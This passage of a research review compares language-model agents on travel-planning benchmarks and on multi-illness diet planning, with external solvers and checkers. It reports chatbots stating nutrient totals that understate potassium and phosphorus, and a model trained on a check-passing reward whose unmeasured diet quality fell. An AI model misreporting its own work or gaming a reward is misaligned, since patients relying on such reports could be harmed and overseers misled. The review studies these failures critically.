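The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some systems had to find the information themselves. Bui and colleagues call their 53% the state of the art, although the last two rows show higher scores from earlier work. Their result is still interesting because their model is so small and they carefully compared their system with an ordinary agent. An agent that used the same model, training method and search tools but planned the trip in sequence reached 44%.

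HiMAP-Travel first gives each day a city and a suggested share of the budget. Copies of the model then plan the days in parallel, while a ledger outside the model records the money spent and the places booked. The ledger rejects any booking that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant, and the model has to choose again. On a smaller set of requests, removing the ledger lowered the success rate from 53% to 43%. But almost half the plans failed even with the ledger, because a rejection doesn't indicate which earlier choice to change.

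HiMAP-Travel met 94.6% of the individual common-sense constraints, and 67% of its plans met all eight. If failures were independent, 64% of plans would meet all eight (0.946^8), so multiplying the individual rates predicts the result quite well here.

### What a formal solver needs

A formal solver is a program that takes a set of exact conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. In the system by Hao and colleagues, the language model doesn't choose the hotel. It turns the request into a list of steps, and then turns each step into code that looks up the options and states the conditions. The solver does the choosing. For the trip with the dog, where t is the transport and h is the hotel, the conditions would be:

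cost(t) + cost(h) + 220 ≤ 800

t is not a flight

h accepts dogs

t gets the travellers to h

The solver considers all of these at once, so it can't get stuck with an early choice as a step-by-step planner can. It would return the coach and the central hotel. But if the model left out the last condition, the solver might return the train and the hotel outside the city. That plan would meet every condition the solver received, but the two people and their dog would be stranded at the station.

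The solver needs a complete and exact translation of the request, and a database with every price and timetable mentioned in the conditions. Hao and colleagues gave the model three worked examples with human-written code, and adjusted the instructions using other requests from the benchmark's training set. They allowed the solver up to 30 minutes per request because there are so many possible combinations. Every request in TravelPlanner has a solution, so the 6% of requests that failed probably did so because the translation was faulty or the solver ran out of time.

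TravelPlanner suits this method unusually well because it has a fixed database and a short list of known constraint types. A real traveller might ask for a hotel "with some character". Hao and colleagues showed that the method can handle some new constraints, such as non-stop flights or particular airlines, but those are still easy to state exactly.

Solvers can also explain why a request is impossible by identifying conditions that conflict. In one example, there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the model looked up where the traveller could fly and suggested another destination. Hao and colleagues tested this approach on two sets of impossible requests, 51 in total. After simulated users replied to its suggestions, the system found a workable plan for an average of 82% of requests in one set and 92% in the other. Suggesting changes in this way is more useful than answering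 without a warning, as chatbots usually did in the *ConInstruct* test.

### TREK and the best agents of mid-2026

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents without a solver on 800 requests, including 267 that were impossible to meet (the other 533 were possible). Code checks the plans against an invented database of flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 real cities. A plan counts as fully feasible only if it passes every check that applies. The table shows four of the agents.

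| Model | Fully feasible plans | All the traveller's needs met | Nothing invented | Schedule physically possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 50.7% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.1% | 32.8% | 92.9% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.9% | 30.2% | 94.6% | 14.1% |
| Nova Pro | 0.0% | 5.1% | 72.2% | 6.8% |

The median agent produced a fully feasible plan for only 6.6% of the solvable requests. GPT-5.6 was far ahead of the rest, and it also recognized 97% of the impossible requests and gave the right reason. (The instructions listed the three possible reasons, which must have helped.)

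For most agents, inventing hotels was no longer the main problem. Some of the places counted as invented in the third column are real. For example, Nova Pro planned a visit to Hagia Sophia in Istanbul, which isn't in the database.

Weaker agents often scheduled visits during closing hours or left too little time to get from one place to the next. A free tool gave the exact travel time for each journey, but agents that used it could still fail to allow enough time. Qwen3-Next used the tool on 96% of the tasks, and 94% of its plans that were checked for travel time still included impossible journeys.

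GPT-5.6 failed the journey check only 13% of the time and went over budget in about 5% of plans. It did much worse on unstated needs, which Qi and colleagues call implicit needs, failing to meet them in full on 53.7% of the tasks that had any. The 50.7% in the table covers stated and unstated needs together, but most of the shortfall comes from the unstated ones. About 15% of all tasks had no unstated needs. If that share is the same among the solvable tasks, a model that matched GPT-5.6 on unstated needs and did everything else perfectly would score only about 54%.

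### How TREK decides what a traveller needs

The needs are "unstated" only in the sense that the request gives the type of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "business travelers", without listing what they need. The agent is also told that this description is a requirement, that it affects the score, and that the search tools can filter by facility. It then has to work out which facilities to look for. Qi and colleagues leave for future work a harder test in which the request would mention only that someone's grandmother struggles with stairs.

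Each of 13 kinds of traveller has a list of suitable facilities, and a booking passes if it has at least one of them. This rule can be too lenient. The hotel list for disabled travellers includes ramps, adapted bathrooms and Braille signs, so a hotel with Braille signs but no ramp would pass even if the traveller uses a wheelchair. The rule can also be too strict. The attraction list for business travellers contains only high-speed Wi-Fi, so a museum without it fails even if the traveller likes museums.

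Qi and colleagues cite surveys showing that these groups exist and have particular concerns, but acknowledge that the surveys don't establish which individual facilities the groups need. They chose the lists of facilities themselves, so that code could check them. Every agent therefore gets the same test, but failing it doesn't always mean that a real traveller would be unhappy.

A plan must also pass every check to count as a success. A request can name up to three kinds of traveller, and the code checks their needs separately for each city and each kind of booking. A trip for two kinds of traveller to two cities, with a hotel and an attraction in each, has eight checks. An agent that passed each check 90% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all eight only 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 could therefore have scored 46.3% while choosing individual hotels and attractions fairly well,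 so it would be useful to know the share of individual checks it passed.

Limits on searching may have been another obstacle. Agents could make at most 15 paid tool calls, including the one that submitted the plan, and by the benchmark's count a trip to three cities can need 14. Agents could search several cities at once, and the results listed every facility, so it was possible to work within the limit. But the instructions warned against searching too much, which may have discouraged agents from looking again for a more suitable hotel.

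Ten doctoral researchers and five people from the travel industry rated the reference plans for realism and practicality, giving them an average of 4.25 out of 5. They didn't rate the agents' plans, and no one measured how often a person would succeed at the same tasks. The reference plans prove that a perfect score is possible, but a human travel agent working under the same rules might also miss a detail such as the museum's Wi-Fi.

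### Possible but exhausting trips

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan trips that travellers would enjoy without wearing themselves out. It covered 18 models and 153 conversations about trips in China. Each model is given a profile of the traveller, such as a preference for a relaxed pace or a low tolerance for walking, and has to write a plan timed to the minute. The user then changes the request, or something goes wrong with the weather or transport.

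Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best plans overall. The figures below are its average scores, where 1 is perfect, on the plans that Chen and colleagues call valid. "Valid" means only that the model wrote a plan when it should have, instead of asking a question or giving up.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Dates, hotels, party size and budget | 0.95 or more each |
| Restaurants | 0.84 |
| Transport | 0.82 |
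| Attractions | 0.81 |
| Comfort and pace | 0.39 |

The model could usually satisfy the first four requirements by choosing suitable options and adding up the costs. Pace is different because it depends on how the bookings combine. A morning at a palace, an afternoon at a museum and an evening market can each suit a traveller who wants a relaxed holiday, but all three on one day may be too much. The trip that went over budget also consisted of individually reasonable bookings, but the model can add up prices, and it has no similar total for tiredness.

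Another possible reason is that published itineraries often include as many sights as will fit, so a model may treat a packed day as normal. The study doesn't test that explanation.

Planning was less reliable when a trip had to change. When bad weather or a closure disrupted a trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right kind of response, usually a new plan, 90% of the time. But the new plans met only 60% of the new requirements on average and kept 77% of the earlier ones that still applied. Moving an outdoor visit to avoid rain can affect lunch, the next journey and whether the next place will still be open.

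### Whether the pace scores can be trusted

Code calculates the score for comfort and pace from fixed limits that the model isn't given. For a traveller who wants a relaxed trip, a plan gets full marks for at most three attractions on its busiest day, half marks for four and nothing for five or more. It also gets full marks if its longest day lasts no more than ten hours, and half marks for ten to twelve. Other rules cover early starts, late finishes, rest breaks, long journeys and time spent outdoors in bad weather.

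These limits are sensible but somewhat arbitrary. An eleven-hour day, such as leaving the hotel at nine and finishing dinner at eight, would lose half the marks for the rule on day length, though many people would call it normal on holiday. Chen and colleagues cite research on tourist fatigue to justify measuring such things, but they acknowledge that it doesn't supply the exact numbers, which they say future work should calibrate with real travellers.

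They also report that 99% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans had some problem with pace. A rate that high may mean that the standard is too strict, or that a single tight connection in a week counts as a problem. The low average score of 0.39 is better evidence because it gives partial credit. But it shows only that the model's plans were busier than these rules allow, and it is unknown how many travellers would agree with the rules.

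As a second check, four language models played the traveller and rated every activity from 1 to 5 for things such as tiredness and stress. On a converted scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 18 models with 0.518, and the lowest score was 0.476. A score of 0.518 is equivalent to 3.1 out of 5, and the judges' instructions define 3 as acceptable with visible tradeoffs. The scores are too close together to show much about which model plans the most pleasant trips.

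No one went on these trips, and no travellers rated the plans. Human reviewers read the judges' reasons for 50 plans, covering 1,825 activities, and found that 93% of the scores and reasons were consistent with the plan and the scoring rules. In one mistake, a judge marked down a 09:02 start for being early. The review shows that the judges mostly followed their instructions, but a language model can follow instructions about tiredness and still misjudge how tired a 70-year-old would be after visiting three temples.

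### Where performance now drops

TREK and Trip+ use different models, cities and rules, yet both found that the best model usually handled the budget and had most trouble with the traveller's comfort or special needs. In 2024, models could hardly produce a coherent plan. By mid-2026 the best ones often could, and more of their remaining failures involved needs the user had described only in general terms. The direction of this change is more certain than its size, because the researchers chose the facilities and limits that define success.

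This applies only to the best models. Most of the agents in TREK still had serious trouble with timing, and several often went over budget or left out a city.

The results may also be out of date, because GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have successors that these papers don't cover. Scores on ComplexConstraints rose sharply in the second half of 2026, so a similar rise on travel plans wouldn't be surprising. Qi and colleagues couldn't test any Claude model because none was available where they ran the experiment.

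Travellers can avoid some of these problems by turning a general description into exact conditions. GPT-5.6 missed an explicit requirement in 13% of tasks, and a need implied only by the kind of traveller in 54%. It will probably do better with "a hotel with a lift, at most three sights a day, and back by eight" than with "a relaxed trip for my parents". Neither study tested rewriting requests like this, but the user or a solver can also check whether a plan meets exact conditions.

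The agent could also ask travellers about their needs. TREK forbids questions, and in Trip+ the model should ask only when something important is missing or contradictory. By contrast, part of the benchmark in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) draws on real users' requests and tests whether agents can bring out unstated preferences through conversation. Pace, for example, varies so much between people that a short question about how much the travellers want to do each day may be more reliable than any fixed list.

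## Weekly diets for people with several illnesses

Many requirements of a medical diet are exact numbers that anyone can look up in clinical guidelines or on drug labels. The difficulty for someone with several illnesses is finding food that meets all of these requirements at once, every day.

In *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested language models by asking them to plan seven-day diets, including the weight of every food. Each diet was for a participant in NHANES, a US government survey that records people's health, medicines and recent meals. The largest group in the study has 4,993 people with at least two of four conditions: high blood pressure, diabetes, cardiovascular disease and chronic kidney disease. About half of them take five or more prescription medicines.

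The clinical rules come from five guidelines and the labels of 20 drug products. Which rules apply depends on a person's illnesses, medicines and test results. For example, someone who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol must avoid grapefruit. The researchers added checks to keep the diets varied, realistic and close to what each person already eats. An independent dietitian approved all the rules and thresholds without changes. Software tests each diet, which passes only if it meets every rule and check that applies to that person.

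### How one patient's limits interact

Suppose a woman weighs 70 kg and has high blood pressure and moderate kidney disease. She takes spironolactone, a medicine that makes the body hold on to potassium, and too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm. She usually eats about 1,800 calories a day, including a banana at breakfast, tinned soup at lunch, and chicken with a baked potato for dinner. The study's rules would give her these requirements:

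| Reason | Requirement |
|---|---|
| High blood pressure | At most 2,300 mg of sodium a day |
| Kidney disease | At most 56 g of protein and 1,000 mg of phosphorus a day |
| Spironolactone | At most 2,400 mg of potassium a day |
| Usual intake | 1,080 to 2,520 calories a day, averaging 1,440 to 2,160 over the week |
| Eating habits | At least 30% of calories from foods she already eats or similar ones |

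Tinned soup is often very salty. She could make her own and use a salt substitute, but many substitutes are potassium chloride, which would add to her potassium intake. Eating more fruit, vegetables and beans, the usual advice for high blood pressure, would also add to it. Her banana has about 420 mg of potassium and a 200-gram baked potato about 1,070 mg, so together they use over 60% of her potassium limit.

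Replacing the potato with rice solves most of that. If her protein is still too high, she needs a smaller portion of chicken, which also lowers her phosphorus but leaves her short of calories. Bread would make up the calories but bring back some of the salt, so olive oil or more rice would be better. Once one day's menu works, she can't repeat it all week, because the study limits most foods to four days a week and requires at least 21 different foods. She also can't switch to a completely new diet, because of the rule about familiar foods.

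### What happens when models know the rules

Thirteen models planned diets for a separate group of 150 people, whom Wu and colleagues chose from a set that covers a wide range of rules. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced only four diets that passed. The table gives the all-constraints rates for four models with different kinds of help.

| Model | No help | Rules in the prompt | Optional tools | Software checks every draft |
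|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.7% |

Adding the rules to the prompt reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's clinical violations across the 150 diets from 1,459 to 903, which is still an average of six per weekly diet.

The optional tools let a model look up foods, check a diet and adjust its portions. GPT-6.1 Sol called the checker for only nine of the 150 people, and none of its diets passed. Giving a model access to a checker is therefore very different from always running one.

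Having a limit also doesn't help much if the model's estimates of the nutrients in the food are wrong. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (Shi, Hamdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four chatbots from early 2025, using 50 imaginary patients on haemodialysis, a treatment in which a machine filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Each request stated the patient's daily limits and asked for one day's meals with nutrient totals.

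In at least 96% of their plans, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reported potassium totals that were within the limit or at most 10% over it. Shi and colleagues then looked up the same foods in official databases. ChatGPT's potassium total was within 10% of the database figure in only 40% of plans, Claude's in 10% and Gemini's in 8%. On average, all four chatbots understated potassium and phosphorus, which is more dangerous for these patients than overstating them.

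An earlier study, *Application of ChatGPT to support nutritional recommendations*, found that ChatGPT-4 understated the potassium in its own recipes for dialysis patients by 49% and the phosphorus by 54%. More recent chatbots can also make large errors. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* tested free chatbots in March 2026 and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the calories in its menus by an average of 531 a day. For each of the six patients, it wrote a plan that listed at least 1,400 calories for a day that supplied fewer than 1,200. Asking a chatbot to add up its own menu is therefore a poor safety check.

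### The check-and-revise loop

Wu and colleagues' system, Noura, leaves the choice of foods to the model and the arithmetic to an external checker and a solver:

1. The model drafts a week of meals with portions.
2. Software matches each food to an entry in a US government nutrient database.
3. The solver adjusts each day's portions to fit the numerical limits.
4. The checker tests the clinical rules, each day's balance and the week as a whole.
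5. If anything fails, the software tells the model which checks failed, by how much and which foods contributed most, and suggests changes. The model writes four alternative sets of replacement meals.
6. The software puts all four through the same steps and continues with the best one.

The loop ends when a diet passes or after three rounds of revisions. The software ranks the alternatives by counting violations of the rules that are most dangerous to break, and uses less serious problems only to break ties. A diet with too much potassium for the patient therefore always ranks below one whose only problem is that it repeats too many foods.

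The portion step is a linear program, which means that the solver minimizes a sum while keeping to limits that are also sums:

minimize Σᵢ |gᵢ − tᵢ| / max(tᵢ, 1) + Σⱼ λⱼsⱼ

subject to Ag ≤ b + s, l ≤ g ≤ u, s ≥ 0

Here tᵢ is the weight in grams the model proposed for food i, and gᵢ is the weight the solver chooses. Ag gives the day's nutrient totals, and b gives the limits. sⱼ is any remaining excess over limit j, and λⱼ is the penalty for it, which ranges from 100 for a minor rule to 100,000 for a critical one. The bounds l and u normally keep each portion between half and twice the proposed weight, but both are zero for a forbidden food.

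Suppose the woman's draft has 300 mg too much potassium. The solver cuts her potato from 200 to about 144 grams, which removes the excess and adds only 0.28 to the first sum. Cutting the banana instead would mean removing 71% of it, which would add more to the sum and go below the lower bound. If the draft had 900 mg too much, halving both foods would remove only about 745 mg. Unless smaller portions of her other foods could make up the difference, the model would have to choose different foods, which it can do in the revision rounds.

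ShanLiangRen, the meal planner by Xie and colleagues, uses a similar loop. The travel system with a formal solver went further by using the solver to choose the bookings. This is easier for a few hotels than for a diet that has to suit someone's tastes and habits.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Wu and colleagues removed parts one at a time to find out what each contributes, using the small model Qwen3-14B and 300 people. Weekly problems in the table include repeated foods and days that are too similar.

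| Version | Diets that passed | Clinical violations | Weekly problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete loop | 17.0% | 232 | 674 |
| One alternative per round | 13.3% | 333 | 860 |
| No portion solver | 4.7% | 1,372 | 1,124 |
| No suggested changes | 4.7% | 412 | 1,939 |
| No information lookups | 24.7% | 187 | 509 |

Removing the solver and removing the suggested changes lowered the pass rate equally, but for different reasons. Without the solver, the model broke almost six times as many clinical rules. Without the suggestions, its diets had nearly three times as many weekly problems, which the solver can't fix because it works on one day at a time and doesn't choose the foods.

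Removing the tool for looking up information increased the number of diets that passed. It also lowered the diets' average score on the Healthy Eating Index, which measures how well a diet follows general US guidelines, from 79.3 to 76.1 out of 100.

Reviewing its own diets barely helped Qwen3-14B. When it had the rules but no results from the checker, 0.7% of the diets passed. The improvement with the checker's results seems to come from new information about what is wrong rather than from the review itself.

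The loop also needs a capable model. The loop raised GPT-6.1 Sol to 90.7%, but OpenBioLLM-8B, a small model with medical training, reached only 1.3%. A model that keeps proposing unsuitable foods will run out of rounds before it finds a diet that passes.

Training can help. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on diets and revisions that the loop had corrected, some from Qwen3-14B's own attempts and some from GPT-6 Luna's. In the group of 4,993 people, training raised the model's pass rate within the loop from 24.0% to 72.5%. The trained model also broke fewer clinical rules than GPT-6 Luna with the same software (39 compared with 91), although more of GPT-6 Luna's diets passed overall.

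But rewarding a model for passing checks can worsen qualities the checks don't measure. Another version of Qwen3-14B, trained only on its own attempts, had a final training stage that rewarded drafts with fewer problems. Its diets then included more familiar foods, but their Healthy Eating Index score, which wasn't part of the reward, fell from 74.0 to 68.9.

### Good days and good weeks

Small failure rates add up quickly over a week. Without help, GPT-6 Luna failed about 17% of the clinical checks, each covering one rule on one day, for the 4,993 people. Only 31.0% of the days it planned passed every daily check, and 1.9% of the weeks passed completely.

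Failures must cluster by person. About 95 people got a week that passed, even though a week also has to meet rules about variety and repetition that the daily figure leaves out. If the days were independent, only 0.03% of weeks would have seven good days (0.31^7), or one or two people in the whole group. Clustering makes sense because a patient's rules stay the same all week. A model that gets someone's potassium limit wrong on Monday will probably get it wrong again on Tuesday, while a person with only a few easy rules may get seven good days.

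With the loop, GPT-6 Luna got 98.9% of days and 82.6% of weeks right. Even if every bad day fell in a different person's week, over 92% of people would have had seven good days. At least 9% of people must therefore have had a diet that failed only on the weekly checks, like the trip in which every booking looked fine but the total was over budget.

Dietary requirements can also work against each other, as patients' actual diets show. *Dietary intake in adults on hemodialysis compared with guideline recommendations* (Saglimbene, Su and colleagues, 2021) compared the diets of 6,906 haemodialysis patients in ten European countries with minimums for calories and protein and maximums for phosphate, potassium, sodium and calcium. Between 25% and 85% of patients met each target, but only 48 (0.7%) met all six.

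Multiplying the six separate rates predicts slightly more, about 0.95%. Most patients met two, three or four of the targets, and very few met nearly all or none, probably because people who eat little stay below the maximums but miss the minimums, while people who eat a lot do the opposite. These patients reported their usual diets from memory and weren't necessarily following a plan, so the result shows that the combination is hard to achieve but doesn't measure how well a dietitian could plan for it.

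### Healthy foods that are wrong for the patient

A diet can fail the weekly test without being dangerous. Wu and colleagues count only a few kinds of violation as critical, such as too much potassium for a patient who must limit it, or alcohol for someone who takes the painkiller tramadol. The table shows how many of the 150 people got a diet with at least one critical violation, and the range across the models tested.

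| Kind of help | People with a critical violation |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0% to 33.3% |
| Rules in the prompt | 4.0% to 30.7% |
| Optional tools | 18.7% to 28.0% |
| Software checks every draft | 2.7% or less |

Without help, GPT-6 Luna made critical errors for 6.2% of people in the larger group, and with the loop it made none. Its 98% failure rate on complete weeks therefore greatly overstates how often its diets are dangerous, but a 6.2% rate of critical errors is still far too high for medical advice.

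Some of these errors involve foods that doctors recommend to most people. *NutriOrion* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested diets for stroke survivors. Fifteen of them took potassium-sparing diuretics, the type of medicine that includes spironolactone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each recommended unsuitable foods, typically bananas, avocados and tomatoes, to 11 of the 15, even though both models could look up drug labels.

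The researchers call this the "healthy food trap" and explain it as a conflict between general advice, such as eating more vegetables, and a rule for a particular medicine. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it included almond milk in nut-free diets. A model can also avoid breaking the drug rules by giving advice too vague to be useful. Llama 3.1 70B broke none of them, but only 18% of its recommendations named a specific food.

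A checker can also apply the wrong rule. The NutriOrion study counts vegetables rich in vitamin K, such as spinach, as errors for people who take warfarin, a blood thinner that vitamin K counteracts. By that standard, GPT-4.1 gave unsuitable advice to 13 of 28 patients. The later Noura study, which also uses the drug label, requires patients' vitamin K intake to stay close to its usual level. Under this rule, someone who regularly eats spinach should keep doing so, and a diet that removes it could fail the check.

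*Med-Diet* reports similar mistakes in plans for real patients. Besides GPT-4o's kelp soup for an overactive thyroid, Llama 3.3 70B suggested high-purine seafood to people with gout, although purines can trigger attacks. The paper also describes ChatGPT menus for haemodialysis patients that came with a note saying they were suitable for kidney patients, even though high-potassium fruit made up as much as 28% of the day's food.

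That example is plausible, but the source that *Med-Diet* cites for it doesn't support it. In *AI-Powered Renal Diet Support*, Qarajeh, Tangpanithandee and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to classify 240 foods by their potassium or phosphorus content, not to write menus. ChatGPT-4 recognized 80 of 81 high-potassium foods but wrongly classified 27 of 68 low-potassium foods as high. A chatbot can therefore identify bananas as high in potassium, so a better explanation for a bad menu may be that it didn't apply this information or add up the portions correctly.

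Adding medical guidelines to a model may help less when a patient has several illnesses. The *Med-Diet* system combines DeepSeek-R1 with guidelines for 17 diseases and a fixed format for diet plans. For common diseases, experts gave its plans an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for DeepSeek-R1 alone. For six patients whose illnesses called for potentially conflicting diets, the scores were 3.94 and 3.69, a difference that could be due to chance. Six patients are too few to show that the benefit disappears, and the experts agreed very little in their ratings of these plans.

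A diet that passes for one patient can harm another. Wu and colleagues took 187 successful diets from the trained Qwen3-14B and tested each one against the rules for the 299 other people in the group. The diet had a critical violation in 20.5% of the 55,913 pairings. Only 25 pairings passed completely, mostly because nearly all the swapped diets broke the rule about familiar foods.

### Whether the comparison is fair

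Comparing 2.7% with 90.7% makes the models look worse than they are, because the unaided models weren't told the rules. No one could guess that a diet needs at least 21 different foods, or that most foods can appear on at most four days. A patient might be happy with the same breakfast all week. It is fairer to compare 90.7% with the 8.0% that GPT-6.1 Sol achieved with the rules in its prompt, though the gap is still very large.

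Most runs also used low reasoning effort. When GPT-6.1 Sol had the rules and used high effort, 7.3% of its diets passed, one diet fewer than with low effort. More reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, although Wu and colleagues didn't test whether it would make the model use the optional tools more often.

The same rules guide the loop's revisions and decide whether the diet passes, which gives the loop another advantage. A high score shows that the system can satisfy a given set of rules, but not that the rules describe a good diet. The Healthy Eating Index gives some independent support, since the loop doesn't use it but still raised Qwen3-14B's score on it from 73.9 to 79.3.

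The calorie targets are more doubtful. Unless a doctor sets another target, each person's target stays close to the number of calories they reported eating, even if they need to lose weight. Only 3,363 of the 4,993 people reported a plausible number, so many of the targets are probably wrong. This affects the absolute pass rates more than the comparisons. Training improved Qwen3-14B's pass rate by 48.5 percentage points with the calorie requirements, and by 44.7 points when Wu and colleagues dropped them.

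The most important missing comparison is with dietitians. The dietitian who approved the rules didn't plan any diets under them, so no one knows how many weeks a dietitian would get completely right. *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management* compares dietitians with ChatGPT-4o on an easier task. The dietitians kept saturated fat below the recommended 10% of calories in all three kinds of diet tested, while ChatGPT-4o's menus averaged between 10.9% and 15.6%. But a dietitian without nutrition software might also struggle to meet every limit for a patient with kidney disease, diabetes and five medicines.

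Dietitians are more likely to work with such systems than to compete with them. In a small experiment in *Med-Diet*, two nutritionists wrote plans for nine patients, first alone and a week later by revising the system's drafts. The median time fell from 17.5 to 13 minutes, and experts rated the revised plans higher for accuracy and practicality. The nutritionists had already written plans for the same patients, which may explain part of the improvement. Safety scores rose only slightly, from 3.43 to 3.67 out of 5, which could be due to chance.
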